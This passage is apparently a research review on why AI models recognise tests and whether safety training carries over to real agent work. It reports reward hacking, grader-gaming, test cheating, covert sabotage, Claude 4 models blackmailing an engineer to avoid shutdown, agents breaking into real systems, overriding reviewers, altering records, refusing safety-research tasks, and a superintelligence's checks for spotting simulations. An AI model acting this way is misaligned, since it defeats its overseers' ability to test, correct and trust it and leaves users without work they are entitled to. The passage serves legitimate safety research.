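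They also argue that many of the annoying things models do in ordinary use don't adapt to circumstances. A user can explain that a flattering phrase has the opposite of its intended effect, and the model may agree and then use the phrase again. A model that was cleverly pursuing approval would stop. The habit looks more like a reflex that was rewarded in training and no longer serves its purpose.

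OpenAI's figures from real use fit this view. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only what the models wrote down, so unwritten reasoning about graders could be more common.

Other heavy users report regular cheating in ordinary programming, particularly when an agent works alone for hours on a difficult job. These reports could support either side, because long, unsupervised work resembles graded training more than a conversation does. The agent might cheat because the work looks graded, or because nobody is there to correct it.

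The two positions are closer than they sound. Højmark and colleagues say reward-seeking can depend on the situation, and expect that a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler rules of thumb in ordinary chat. The versions of o3 they tested also had no safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe a released product. Their results show that flexible pursuit of a grader's approval exists and can grow during training, but not how often it occurs in ordinary work.

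An experiment could help settle this by giving a model the same job twice, once with a score after every attempt and once with the scoring criteria offered as advice. Some users who have tried this informally say that scoring makes the model fixate on the score and ignore what they wanted. If a controlled study found the same, companies that automatically score each attempt at ordinary work and return the score to the model could be causing behaviour that would not appear in a conversation.

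### Mistaking real systems for exercises

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat something real as an exercise. In 2026, developers disclosed several cases in which agents broke into real computer systems during training or evaluation runs. In one, an instance of Claude convinced itself that it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it wasn't.

Not every such break-in is a mistake of this kind. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is closer to pursuing the grader than to being confused about what is real. The agents really were in a test, but the system they attacked was outside it.

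Sonnet 4.5 had shown a milder form of the confusion. In a scenario about AI agents secretly working together, it correctly judged the setup suspicious, but some of its reasons were poor. It treated its role as an autonomous agent and its ability to edit configuration files as warning signs, although both are fairly common in real work. Anthropic expected such refusals to be rare in deployment and thought it safer for a model to question an outlandish situation than to go along with something harmful.

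That is true if suspicion leads to caution. A model that suspects a test can behave well because someone may be judging its conduct, but it can also behave recklessly because it infers that nothing it does will have consequences. Contrast Security's coordinator agent reasoned the second way when it overrode its reviewers because of a directory name.

Unrealistic training could make this worse. If every server, company and customer in training is imaginary, a model never loses reward by assuming that nothing it interacts with is real. Odd environments might also teach a model to treat more situations as fake, including strange but real ones. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

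### Unrealistic detail, repeated templates or guessing the grader?

Unrealistic detail helps explain which tests a model notices, but it is less useful for explaining why models notice tests more often as training continues. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher without a filter that rejected some implausible messages from the auditor, so realism clearly matters. But Anthropic also compared early and late versions of the model on the same prompts, and OpenAI did the same with o3. The tests were equally unrealistic for both versions, so the increase must come from a change in the models.

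Repeating a few templates in training probably contributed to Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The model mentioned tests in over 80% of the honeypots, which closely resembled its training, and in only 10% of the financial crime scenarios. However, it also mentioned them in every research sabotage scenario, and Opus 4.5 ended up mentioning tests about as often without training on honeypots. Measuring the effect of repetition would require training otherwise identical models, some on a few versions of the same scenarios and others on many, which none of these studies did.

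Reward for guessing what a grader wants best explains the growth of test recognition in o3. It explains why recognition increased without any alignment scenarios, why the model searched for a grading program, and why its beliefs about the grader had a growing effect. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.5 describes a related process, in which a model that learns to ask why someone wrote a prompt also learns to guess the purpose behind it. But most of the direct evidence comes from one series of models. The Olmo results also show that some recognition exists before any training with rewards, and that training by imitation can strengthen it.

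This is a problem for a version of the proposal that randomizes only surface details. Changing the names, colours and layout of every task may stop a model from relying on any one of them, but each episode still ends with a grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that broadening the training tasks won't by itself remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that pursues the goals its developers intended. Greater variety could even favour the reward-seeking model, since predicting what the grader will reward is one of the few strategies that works in every task.

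## Does good behaviour learned on artificial tasks carry over to real work?

Good behaviour learned on artificial tasks carries over in part. Models trained to behave well on one kind of artificial task often behave better on others too, but a change as simple as giving the model tools can undo much of the improvement. Researchers have mostly trained models on one artificial task and tested them on another, so their results measure transfer between artificial settings. Real work may differ from those settings more than they differ from each other.

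### From conversation to tools

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that good behaviour learned in chat may not fully carry over to work as an agent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to the hacking. Researchers call this wider effect of narrow bad training emergent misalignment. The team then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards the answers people prefer, on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

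Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar split by training GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of examples, 20% of them code with undisclosed security flaws and the rest helpful conversation. The trained model gave misaligned answers to open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. All the bad examples were code and all the good ones were conversation, so the format reliably indicated which behaviour to imitate. The trainers would have needed good examples in the form of code to change that, not just more varied conversations.

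Models that nobody has deliberately corrupted show a gap between conversation and tools too. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote harmful requests in matched versions, one for ordinary chat and others for a model with tools such as a wire transfer or a patient database. They counted how often a model refused a request in chat and then made an unsafe tool call for the matching one:

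| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, the reminders lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The tool versions also named particular tools, so some of the gap between settings may come from the change in wording.

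Training on written refusals can carry over to tool use in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports this for three combinations of model and training method, but the training didn't carry over cleanly in every model. The paper describes these results as a pilot with a single run each.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes new situations from new scaffolds, where a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. Developers who train only on chat can vary the situation as much as they like, but the scaffold stays the same, just as the coin in CoinRun is always at the far right.

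Learning to act safely may also require more varied training tasks than learning a skill does. Slutzky and Slor (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one, using a simulated drone and a language model that worked with customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. Slutzky and Slor argue that how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all. If they are right, an agent will likely need more tasks to learn to be safe than it needs levels to learn a game.

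### More scenarios or better reasons

Anthropic thinks a gap of this kind explains why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional office to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model's original training data predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so it could not have read about that test.

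| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations giving a user ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15% result is surprising because the model had imitated about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests, yet it still gave in about two-thirds as often as before. The researchers then generated new answers to such scenarios with an instruction to think about ethics and rules, and removed the instruction before training. This worked much better, so the problem with the earlier data was largely the answers, not a shortage of scenarios.

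The advice conversations were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, without any tools. Even so, training on them worked as well as training on a honeypot dataset 28 times the size. It also gave the best results in a broader automated audit, whereas training on the imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour outside the scenarios they imitated.

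Chat training can improve an agent's behaviour if the answers explain the reasons for behaving well. The last step in preparing the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The dilemmas were just as varied with or without the rewriting, so variety alone achieved very little here.

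A program could randomize honeypots by generating any number of fictional companies, engineers and compromising emails. But if every answer shows only the right action, the model may learn little beyond what to do when it sees a compromising email. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

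After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments and found new problems, including agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

### Training a model not to scheme

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, got much wider transfer from a narrow set of tasks. The project, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to stop o3 and o4-mini from taking covert actions, such as lying or hiding important information to reach a goal. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the method in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

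1. Give the model a short set of written principles, such as not to deceive anyone, and let it attempt the training tasks.
2. Keep the attempts in which it behaved well and cited the principles in its reasoning.
3. Train the model to reproduce those attempts without the principles in front of it.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning on similar tasks, rewarding only its actions and never its reasoning.

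Each training task gave the model a job it couldn't finish without secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and say so. Because a model could earn full marks on these tasks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical ones in which the conflict could be resolved honestly. This added decisive variety, as moving the coin did, because a model that refused everything would now lose reward.

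They then tested the models in 26 other environments, which covered sabotage, deliberately poor performance, reward hacking and misrepresenting facts. OpenAI had built some of these from real cases of deception. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. People read the model's reasoning in every flagged run and counted only unambiguous cases. A looser standard would roughly double all these rates.

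As with Sonnet 4.5, some of the improvement could come from recognising tests. The share of o3 runs with written remarks about being tested for alignment roughly doubled, to about 5%, and the model did behave better when it thought it was in a test. When the researchers deleted such remarks and had the model continue without them, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

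These were selected runs, so we can't just subtract their figures from the main result. But if o3 wrote such remarks in only 5% of runs, they can account for at most about 5 points of its 12.6-point fall. Recognition that the model never wrote down could account for more, and nobody has measured how much.

The improvement also lasted through further training. The model in this experiment was then trained on coding with reinforcement learning, using more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. Its covert-action rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%. However, the share of runs in which it cited the principles fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it sometimes reasoned that finishing the task mattered more.

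In a harder trial, the researchers first taught o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then applied the anti-scheming training. The model became much less likely to sabotage GPT-5 at all, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In one case it announced the sabotage, carried it out and then emailed people about it. The researchers still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

This result is encouraging for randomization because developers may not need to cover every kind of task. A narrow set of tasks was enough for broad transfer when the model also learned the principles behind them. But the training tasks and most of the tests were contrived conflicts about honesty, and randomizing the jobs and rules would not change that.

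### Does training change the behaviour or only what counts as training?

A model that behaves well only in situations it associates with training could respond to new training in a way that leaves the problem intact. Suppose its policy works like this, where $T$ is the set of situations it treats as training:

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases}\text{behave as training rewards} & \text{if } x\in T\\ \text{behave in the old way} & \text{if } x\notin T\end{cases}$$

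When developers find misbehaviour in a new kind of situation and train against it, training can remove the misbehaviour by changing the old behaviour, which would help everywhere, or by adding the new situation to $T$, which would help only there. The developers see the same improvement either way. In the second case, they have to repeat the process for every new kind of situation, and the model still misbehaves in the kinds they haven't trained on, without having to plan anything. Researchers call this possibility generalization resistance.

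OpenAI raises a similar concern about models that reason about graders. When such a model wrongly guesses what an alignment task rewards, training may correct the guess more easily than it replaces guessing with the intended motives.

A model could learn what training looks like from two sources. Before any reinforcement learning begins, it may learn from pretraining text about AI companies' methods, published tests and safety research. It may also learn what its own training tasks have in common, which requires no knowledge of AI companies. For example, a model whose pretraining data ended in 2010 could still learn that every training task came with a certain file layout, and treat any other layout as unfamiliar.

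The two sources need different remedies. Developers could remove descriptions of their tests from the text a model reads, which happened by accident for the blackmail scenario because of when Sonnet 4 was originally trained. A model could still remember its own training tasks, though. Randomizing the file layout would make its memory of the layout useless, but wouldn't erase what it has read about how companies test for blackmail. In practice, the sources are hard to separate. In OpenAI's tests, o3 sometimes reasoned about "similar tasks" it seemed to remember, but it may have made them up.

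### Models built to resist generalization

Barzdukas and colleagues built small models that could definitely fail in this way, to see how reinforcement learning would affect them. An earlier version of the work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, appeared in 2026 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. A "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers give a known fault so that they can study it.

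They start from an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies. The model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and that policy earns an average reward of $r_i$ in training. If training can adjust only a score $\eta_i$ for each policy, then

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}},\qquad \frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. A policy that does better than average gains weight, and over time every policy that earns less than the best one disappears. The researchers also prove something less obvious about ties. If two policies both earn the highest reward and some others earn less, the one that started with more weight keeps increasing its lead over the other.

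A policy that behaves well only in training scores the same there as one that behaves well everywhere. In this idealized model, training strengthens an initial leaning towards the first policy.

The Alice and Bob experiment used two such policies. Its six-label version used twenty, each of which answered questions under a different set of three labels from A to F and refused questions under the other three. When the researchers rewarded correct answers under A, D and F, the model converged on the one policy that answered under all three. Its accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

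Another version imitated a proposal called online training, in which developers keep retraining a model on recent real tasks so that training never falls far behind deployment. The labels were years, and the researchers prepared three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later:

| Stage | Policy the model mostly followed | Share of the time | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
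|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Answer up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answer up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After further training on 2026 | Answer up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round of training fixed the year it covered but no later year. However, the researchers had built in the zeros in the last column, because none of the three prepared policies answered questions from 2027. Training produced only the shift from one policy to the next.

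The original two-policy experiment also showed the selection effect with a 27-billion-parameter model instead of a tiny one. The effect appeared again when the two sets were different kinds of question, reading comprehension and school science, instead of the same questions with different artificial labels. The researchers found it hard to make several such changes at once, so they haven't shown the effect in anything close to a normal training process.

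The setup also suggests that training on varied kinds of task could remove policies that are good at only a few kinds. If the mixture of twenty policies had included one more that answered under all six labels, training on five labels would have favoured it, because each of the original policies would have refused under at least two of the five. But this training couldn't have removed a policy that refused only under the sixth label, since it would have done as well as the general policy on the other five.

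The evidence from real models is mixed. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more elsewhere. Generalization resistance would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary narrow learning, which doesn't require the model to have any idea of what training looks like. The anti-scheming results and the advice conversations count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because in both cases training improved behaviour in situations it hadn't covered. They don't rule out a weaker version, because all of those situations were still tests.

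### Simulated users who don't agree

Developers have worked hard to close the loopholes that reward cheating, but models still cheat. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that the training tasks themselves are at fault, because they never give models a consistent idea of when to stop and talk to the user.

The argument begins with a coding task that the model can't solve honestly. In real work, it should tell the user so. But if the training environment has no simulated user, admitting failure never earns reward, while persisting can. A developer might then add tasks that reward the model for reporting a problem, such as a missing file. These tasks tend to be short, so the model may learn to report problems early but never to give up once it has worked for hours. Even if it would otherwise have reported problems on long tasks too, training on long tasks that reward only persistence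 would undo this.

Covering long tasks too would not be enough, because giving up is only one of many reasons to go back to a user. A good programmer also asks for missing details, warns that a request is a bad idea or mentions a small change to the plan. Many companies and contractors build training environments, and they may reward different responses to the same situation. If so, no general rule would fit them all, and the model's best strategy would be to recognise whose environment it is in and behave accordingly. The next best would be to keep working on the task whatever happens.

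Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a request is unclear, 30% of environments reward asking a question and 70% reward proceeding without asking. A model that can't tell the environments apart does best by always proceeding, which earns the reward 70% of the time. A model that can tell them apart earns it every time. The inconsistency therefore rewards the model for learning the features that identify each supplier's environments.

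Randomizing surface details could hide those marks, just as adding a shared object broke the link between camera and instruction for Xing and colleagues' robot. But the model would then default to continuing the task every time. Buying environments from more suppliers could make this worse by adding more disagreement about what the model should do. The remedy would be to agree on the right behaviour, reward it the same way in every environment, and only then vary the surface details.

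The author admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are careless or inconsistent, but does give evidence that rewards are often wrong even in carefully made tasks. Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in a well-known coding benchmark tested for features that the instructions never mentioned. These are tests, not training tasks, but a model trained on such tasks could often earn its reward only by getting round the grader. The argument would also explain why some users see constant cheating and others see none, if their work resembles different suppliers' environments. Developers could check the argument fairly easily by comparing what their own environments reward when a model asks for help.

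### Varying the task or varying the details

Some direct evidence supports training on several very different kinds of material. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, good answers in conversation and reinforcement-learning tasks, and the benefits added up. The documents and stories alone cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none were designed around blackmail. Each addition also brought more training and new content, so variety wasn't the only thing that changed.

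More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested its effect on monitors, which are models that watch other models for misconduct. The varied data reliably helped monitors detect scheming, but it did little for some other kinds of misconduct and made monitors worse at detecting others. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because monitors have to recognise bad behaviour rather than avoid it themselves.

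Kutasov and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing surface variety by itself. They took simple chat environments with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied and complex, but left the user's messages unchanged. Behaviour in the honeypots improved faster when training included these altered environments. They call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the paper's introduction, but describe the improvement as small but significant in the results section.

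So varying the surroundings of a task can help even when the request stays the same. But some of the changes did more than vary the surroundings. The tool descriptions made the chats look more like the agentic tests, and some system prompts described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable, which makes the decision harder. An experiment that changed only names, layout and wording would better isolate the effect of randomization.

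In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour depended partly on the name, which developers could easily vary in training.

Other cues lie in the meaning of the examples, so changing the layout can't remove them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that all had the same form. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

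## Should training be made more realistic, more varied or openly artificial?

The best choice depends on which cue the developer is worried about. More realism removes signs that an environment is fake, and more variety makes those signs unreliable. In openly artificial training, developers leave the signs in place and tell the model what they mean. They can also train the model not to use the signs it detects, however the environment looks. For language models, the best evidence on realism comes from testing models rather than training them. Most experiments on the other options used small models or simple tasks.

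### Tests that look like real work

The coding tests that Souly and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute, published in April 2026, show how closely a test can imitate real use. To check the tests' realism, the researchers took records of the Institute's own staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised the job in each record, and the testing tool re-created those jobs with a simulated user and computer. Three Claude models then compared real and simulated transcripts in pairs and picked the one more likely to come from a test. The best of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than chance.

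This is a good result for imitation, but it measures only what models notice when asked. Accuracy reliably below 50% would mean that the transcripts differ and the models misread the difference, which training could correct. A model trained on thousands of simulated coding sessions might learn to notice more, as Liu and He's image networks did when training rewarded them for it.

The realism also didn't extend to the tests that mattered most. When a task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new transcripts less test-like than ones from the basic version of Petri 74% of the time. But all three models still rated them as more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were high. Across the Institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 version, the rates were 12.7%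 and 17.1%. The tool can also rewind a conversation when the model becomes suspicious and try another approach, so the final version tends to contain less suspicion than the average version.

Some behaviour in the tests did match real use. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 version often refused to help with safety research they objected to, such as making models less inclined to protect themselves. The Institute's staff ran into two similar refusals from Sonnet 4.5 in their own work. In one, they had only asked it to format text describing the test scenarios.

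Anthropic also made its Petri tests more realistic by rewriting implausible scenarios and adding a realism classifier. In trials on 10 models, each change lowered the rate of evaluation awareness.

All of this concerns testing. These results don't show that a model trained in such an environment would behave better.

### What an imitation has to leave out

Tests have to be safe, but useful work often involves some danger. Developers can't let a model they don't yet trust move real money or change a hospital's records during a test, though a deployed agent may need to do those things. The forum post *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* treats this difference as the basic obstacle to realistic testing. However good the imitation is, the model's actions have different consequences in the two settings, and a capable enough model might find signs of that.

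The model could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, and misbehave only in a few situations that no tester could safely have staged. It wouldn't have to be good at telling tests from deployment in general.

The same difference makes test recognition hard to measure. Developers could stage one fake test and one fake deployment and check whether the model behaves differently in the two. But both are safe, so a clever model could correctly treat both as tests. To see how it behaves in a real deployment, they would have to deploy it, which they don't want to do until they know it isn't scheming.

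The post suggests a partial solution for models about as capable as human experts. A trusted team of people, helped by language models, looks for ways to tell the test from deployment. If the team fails, a model of similar ability would probably fail too. This assumes that people notice the same clues as models. They may not, because Liu and He's networks easily beat human experts at a similar task. The post doesn't propose the method for much stronger systems, and it predicts that sufficiently superhuman AI will recognise tests.

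Soares reaches the same conclusion about a superintelligence from the checks it could run. It could try to factor a very large number, which would fail in a simulation that only appeared to have the necessary computing power. It could also make brilliant trades on a stock market and watch the response. Designers could easily fake a billion foolish trades, but would find it much harder to fake how a billion human-level trades would change in response to superhuman ones.

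To fool such a system, its designers would have to intervene directly in its mind to falsify the result of every check, including checks it hadn't thought of when they started. Soares argues that anyone who understood a mind that well could build an AI that didn't need to be fooled.

This argument barely applies to current models, some of which have mistaken real computer systems for exercises. But it suggests that realistic training will offer less protection as models improve.

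### More kinds of decision, in more kinds of setting

Broader training adds unusual decisions and more varied settings, and it doesn't rely on fooling the model. Most training could still focus on expected uses, with a small share set aside for unusual cases. The best evidence for broader training is that varied safety training has improved behaviour in tests it didn't cover.

The main objection is that the model may learn a broader idea of what training looks like. For example, it might learn to be honest only when somebody can check, and graded examples would reward that just as much as honesty everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training on imitation tests gives some reason for this concern, but those scenarios resembled one another, so they are better evidence against repeating a template than against broad variety.

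Training a model to reason about its own goals carries another risk. If most of its training rewards winning at any cost, a few late examples that teach it to conclude it is a helpful assistant will misdescribe what it has become. A model that reasons well might eventually notice the contradiction. Training it to reason about its goals is therefore safer when the rest of training rewards the goals it is taught to see as its own.

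### Teaching indifference with ties

Developers can also vary the answers a model learns from. Many language models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label saying which answer is better. In the method called direct preference optimization, the model's probabilities imply a score for each answer. If $m$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

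which raises winners' scores relative to losers'. If better answers also tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss by giving some weight to length. Length is then a proxy cue for quality.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind won't stop a model from relying on irrelevant features. The paper analyses a simplified model that scores responses by a weighted sum of their features. Even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate labels, an irrelevant feature generally gets some weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that matters.

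Their remedy, *tie training*, has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in other ways, such as length or flattery.
2. Choose one answer in each pair at random and label it the winner.
3. Mix these pairs into the ordinary training data.

Averaged over the random labels, the loss on a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is smallest when $m=0$, where the model has no preference. Suppose the model prefers the more flattering answer by $m=2$. If the random label agrees, the push towards flattery has a strength of about 0.12. If it disagrees, the push away from flattery is about 0.88. The two labels are equally likely, so on average the preference shrinks. Since the answers are equally good, only irrelevant features can have caused the preference, and those are the features that lose weight.

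Random labels make flattery useless for predicting the winner, much as Jakobi's random variation made a sensor's exact value useless for steering.

The theory also estimates the size of the effect. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and let $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ measure how much the irrelevant features vary within ordinary pairs and within ties. In the simplest case, the size of the weights on those features shrinks to at most this fraction of what it was:

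$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

If a quarter of the pairs are ties and the irrelevant features vary five times as much in the ties, the fraction is 0.375. Ties therefore work better when their irrelevant features vary more.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size and street number, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The forum post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* gives results for two kinds of tie as well as for ordinary training:

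| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties also had more data, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate artificial task, a neural network's accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of a large enough training set, accuracy rose to about 70%.

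In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) made better use of a limited number of ties by choosing those on which the model had the strongest preference. The model learns nothing from a tie on which it is already indifferent. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% for chosen ties and 74.6% for random ones. In another task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, choosing the ties raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%, which still left many errors.

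Tie training can work on features that nobody has identified, as long as some tied answers differ in them. This is an advantage over building pairs in which the better answer is less flattering, because a developer has to think of flattery first. To produce tied answers, developers could ask a model to rewrite an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then have people check that each version is as good as the original.

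The main objection, raised by readers of the post, is that a fallible judge may mark two answers as equal when one is worse but more convincing. More careful judging helps, since answers that still seem equal after an hour's checking can teach the model to ignore whatever impresses a judge in the first minute. But ties can't correct an error that the hour's checking also misses. The experiments avoided this problem by using tasks in which the researchers controlled the irrelevant features.

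Ties are also poorly suited to regime cues. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so any training cue in the prompt is the same for both. A model could learn to be indifferent to flattery when a prompt looks like training and still prefer it elsewhere.

### Blocking the cue inside the model

If developers can't remove a regime cue from the environment, they might stop it from reaching the part of the network that chooses actions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a theoretical reason to try. Let $R$ be the regime (test or deployment, equally likely) and $Z$ everything the model observes. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the observations reveal about the regime. If the harm from an action ranges from 0 to $B$, the average harm a policy does in the two regimes can differ by at most

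$$\big|H_{\text{test}}(\pi)-H_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)\big|\le B\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

If the observations reveal nothing about the current regime, the policy has to act the same way in both regimes. The limit holds only if an action does the same harm in both, but the paper allows the harm to differ.

An example shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose a model guesses the regime correctly 55% of the time and misbehaves whenever it guesses "deployment". It will misbehave in 55% of deployments and 45% of tests, a difference of 10 percentage points. Its guess contains only about 0.7% of the information in a perfect cue, yet the formula's limit is also about 10 points. So developers would have to remove almost all the information to guarantee similar behaviour. But the formula gives only the largest possible difference, and as the ten-value example showed, training can keep behaviour the same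 even when a cue reveals a lot.

Santos-Grueiro's method, *regime-blind fine-tuning*, trains two networks against each other. A small one, called a probe, reads the language model's final layer and tries to identify the regime. The language model learns its task while also learning to make the probe fail:

$$\min_\theta\max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\psi)\big]$$

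Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $\psi$ for the probe's. Each $L$ is an error, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the pressure is to hide the regime.

The experiments used two open models and three faults, each tied to a cue in the prompt. As Santos-Grueiro gradually raised the pressure, the faults responded as follows:

| Fault | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a flat-earther that the Earth is flat | Stopped only at the highest pressure | Stopped, then returned at higher pressure |
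| Adds a command that deletes a database table if the year is 2026 | Never stopped | Stopped, then returned at higher pressure |
| Reveals a secret key in debug mode | Stopped at high pressure | Stopped, returned, then stopped again |

The probe's failure didn't reliably show that the method had worked. In Qwen, the probe could no longer identify the flat-earther at about half the highest pressure, but the model kept giving the false answer until the pressure was near its maximum. In Llama, the false answer disappeared while the probe could still identify the user. Santos-Grueiro suggests that when pressure blocks one way of carrying the information, the network may find another. He says the method makes conditional behaviour harder to learn but doesn't guarantee its removal.

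These tests were also tiny. The flat-Earth training set consisted of two sentences, each repeated 60 times, and training lasted 80 steps. Santos-Grueiro measured each fault with one fixed prompt, so a small change in the network could make the fault seem to vanish or return.

A more practical objection is that the probe needs labels. In these experiments it had a regime label for every training example, although Santos-Grueiro suggests that the method could guard against triggers nobody has identified. A developer could label past tests and real use, but not the future situations in which a model might first recognise that its actions have real consequences. Some differences in behaviour are also legitimate. For example, a model should probably give an engineer more technical detail in debug mode, and training that hides the mode could make this harder.

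### Telling the model that bad behaviour is part of the exercise

*Inoculation prompting* takes the opposite approach and gives the model an obvious cue. It is meant for training data that contains something undesirable, such as code with security flaws:

1. Add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the undesirable behaviour or explains it.
2. Train on the data as usual.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

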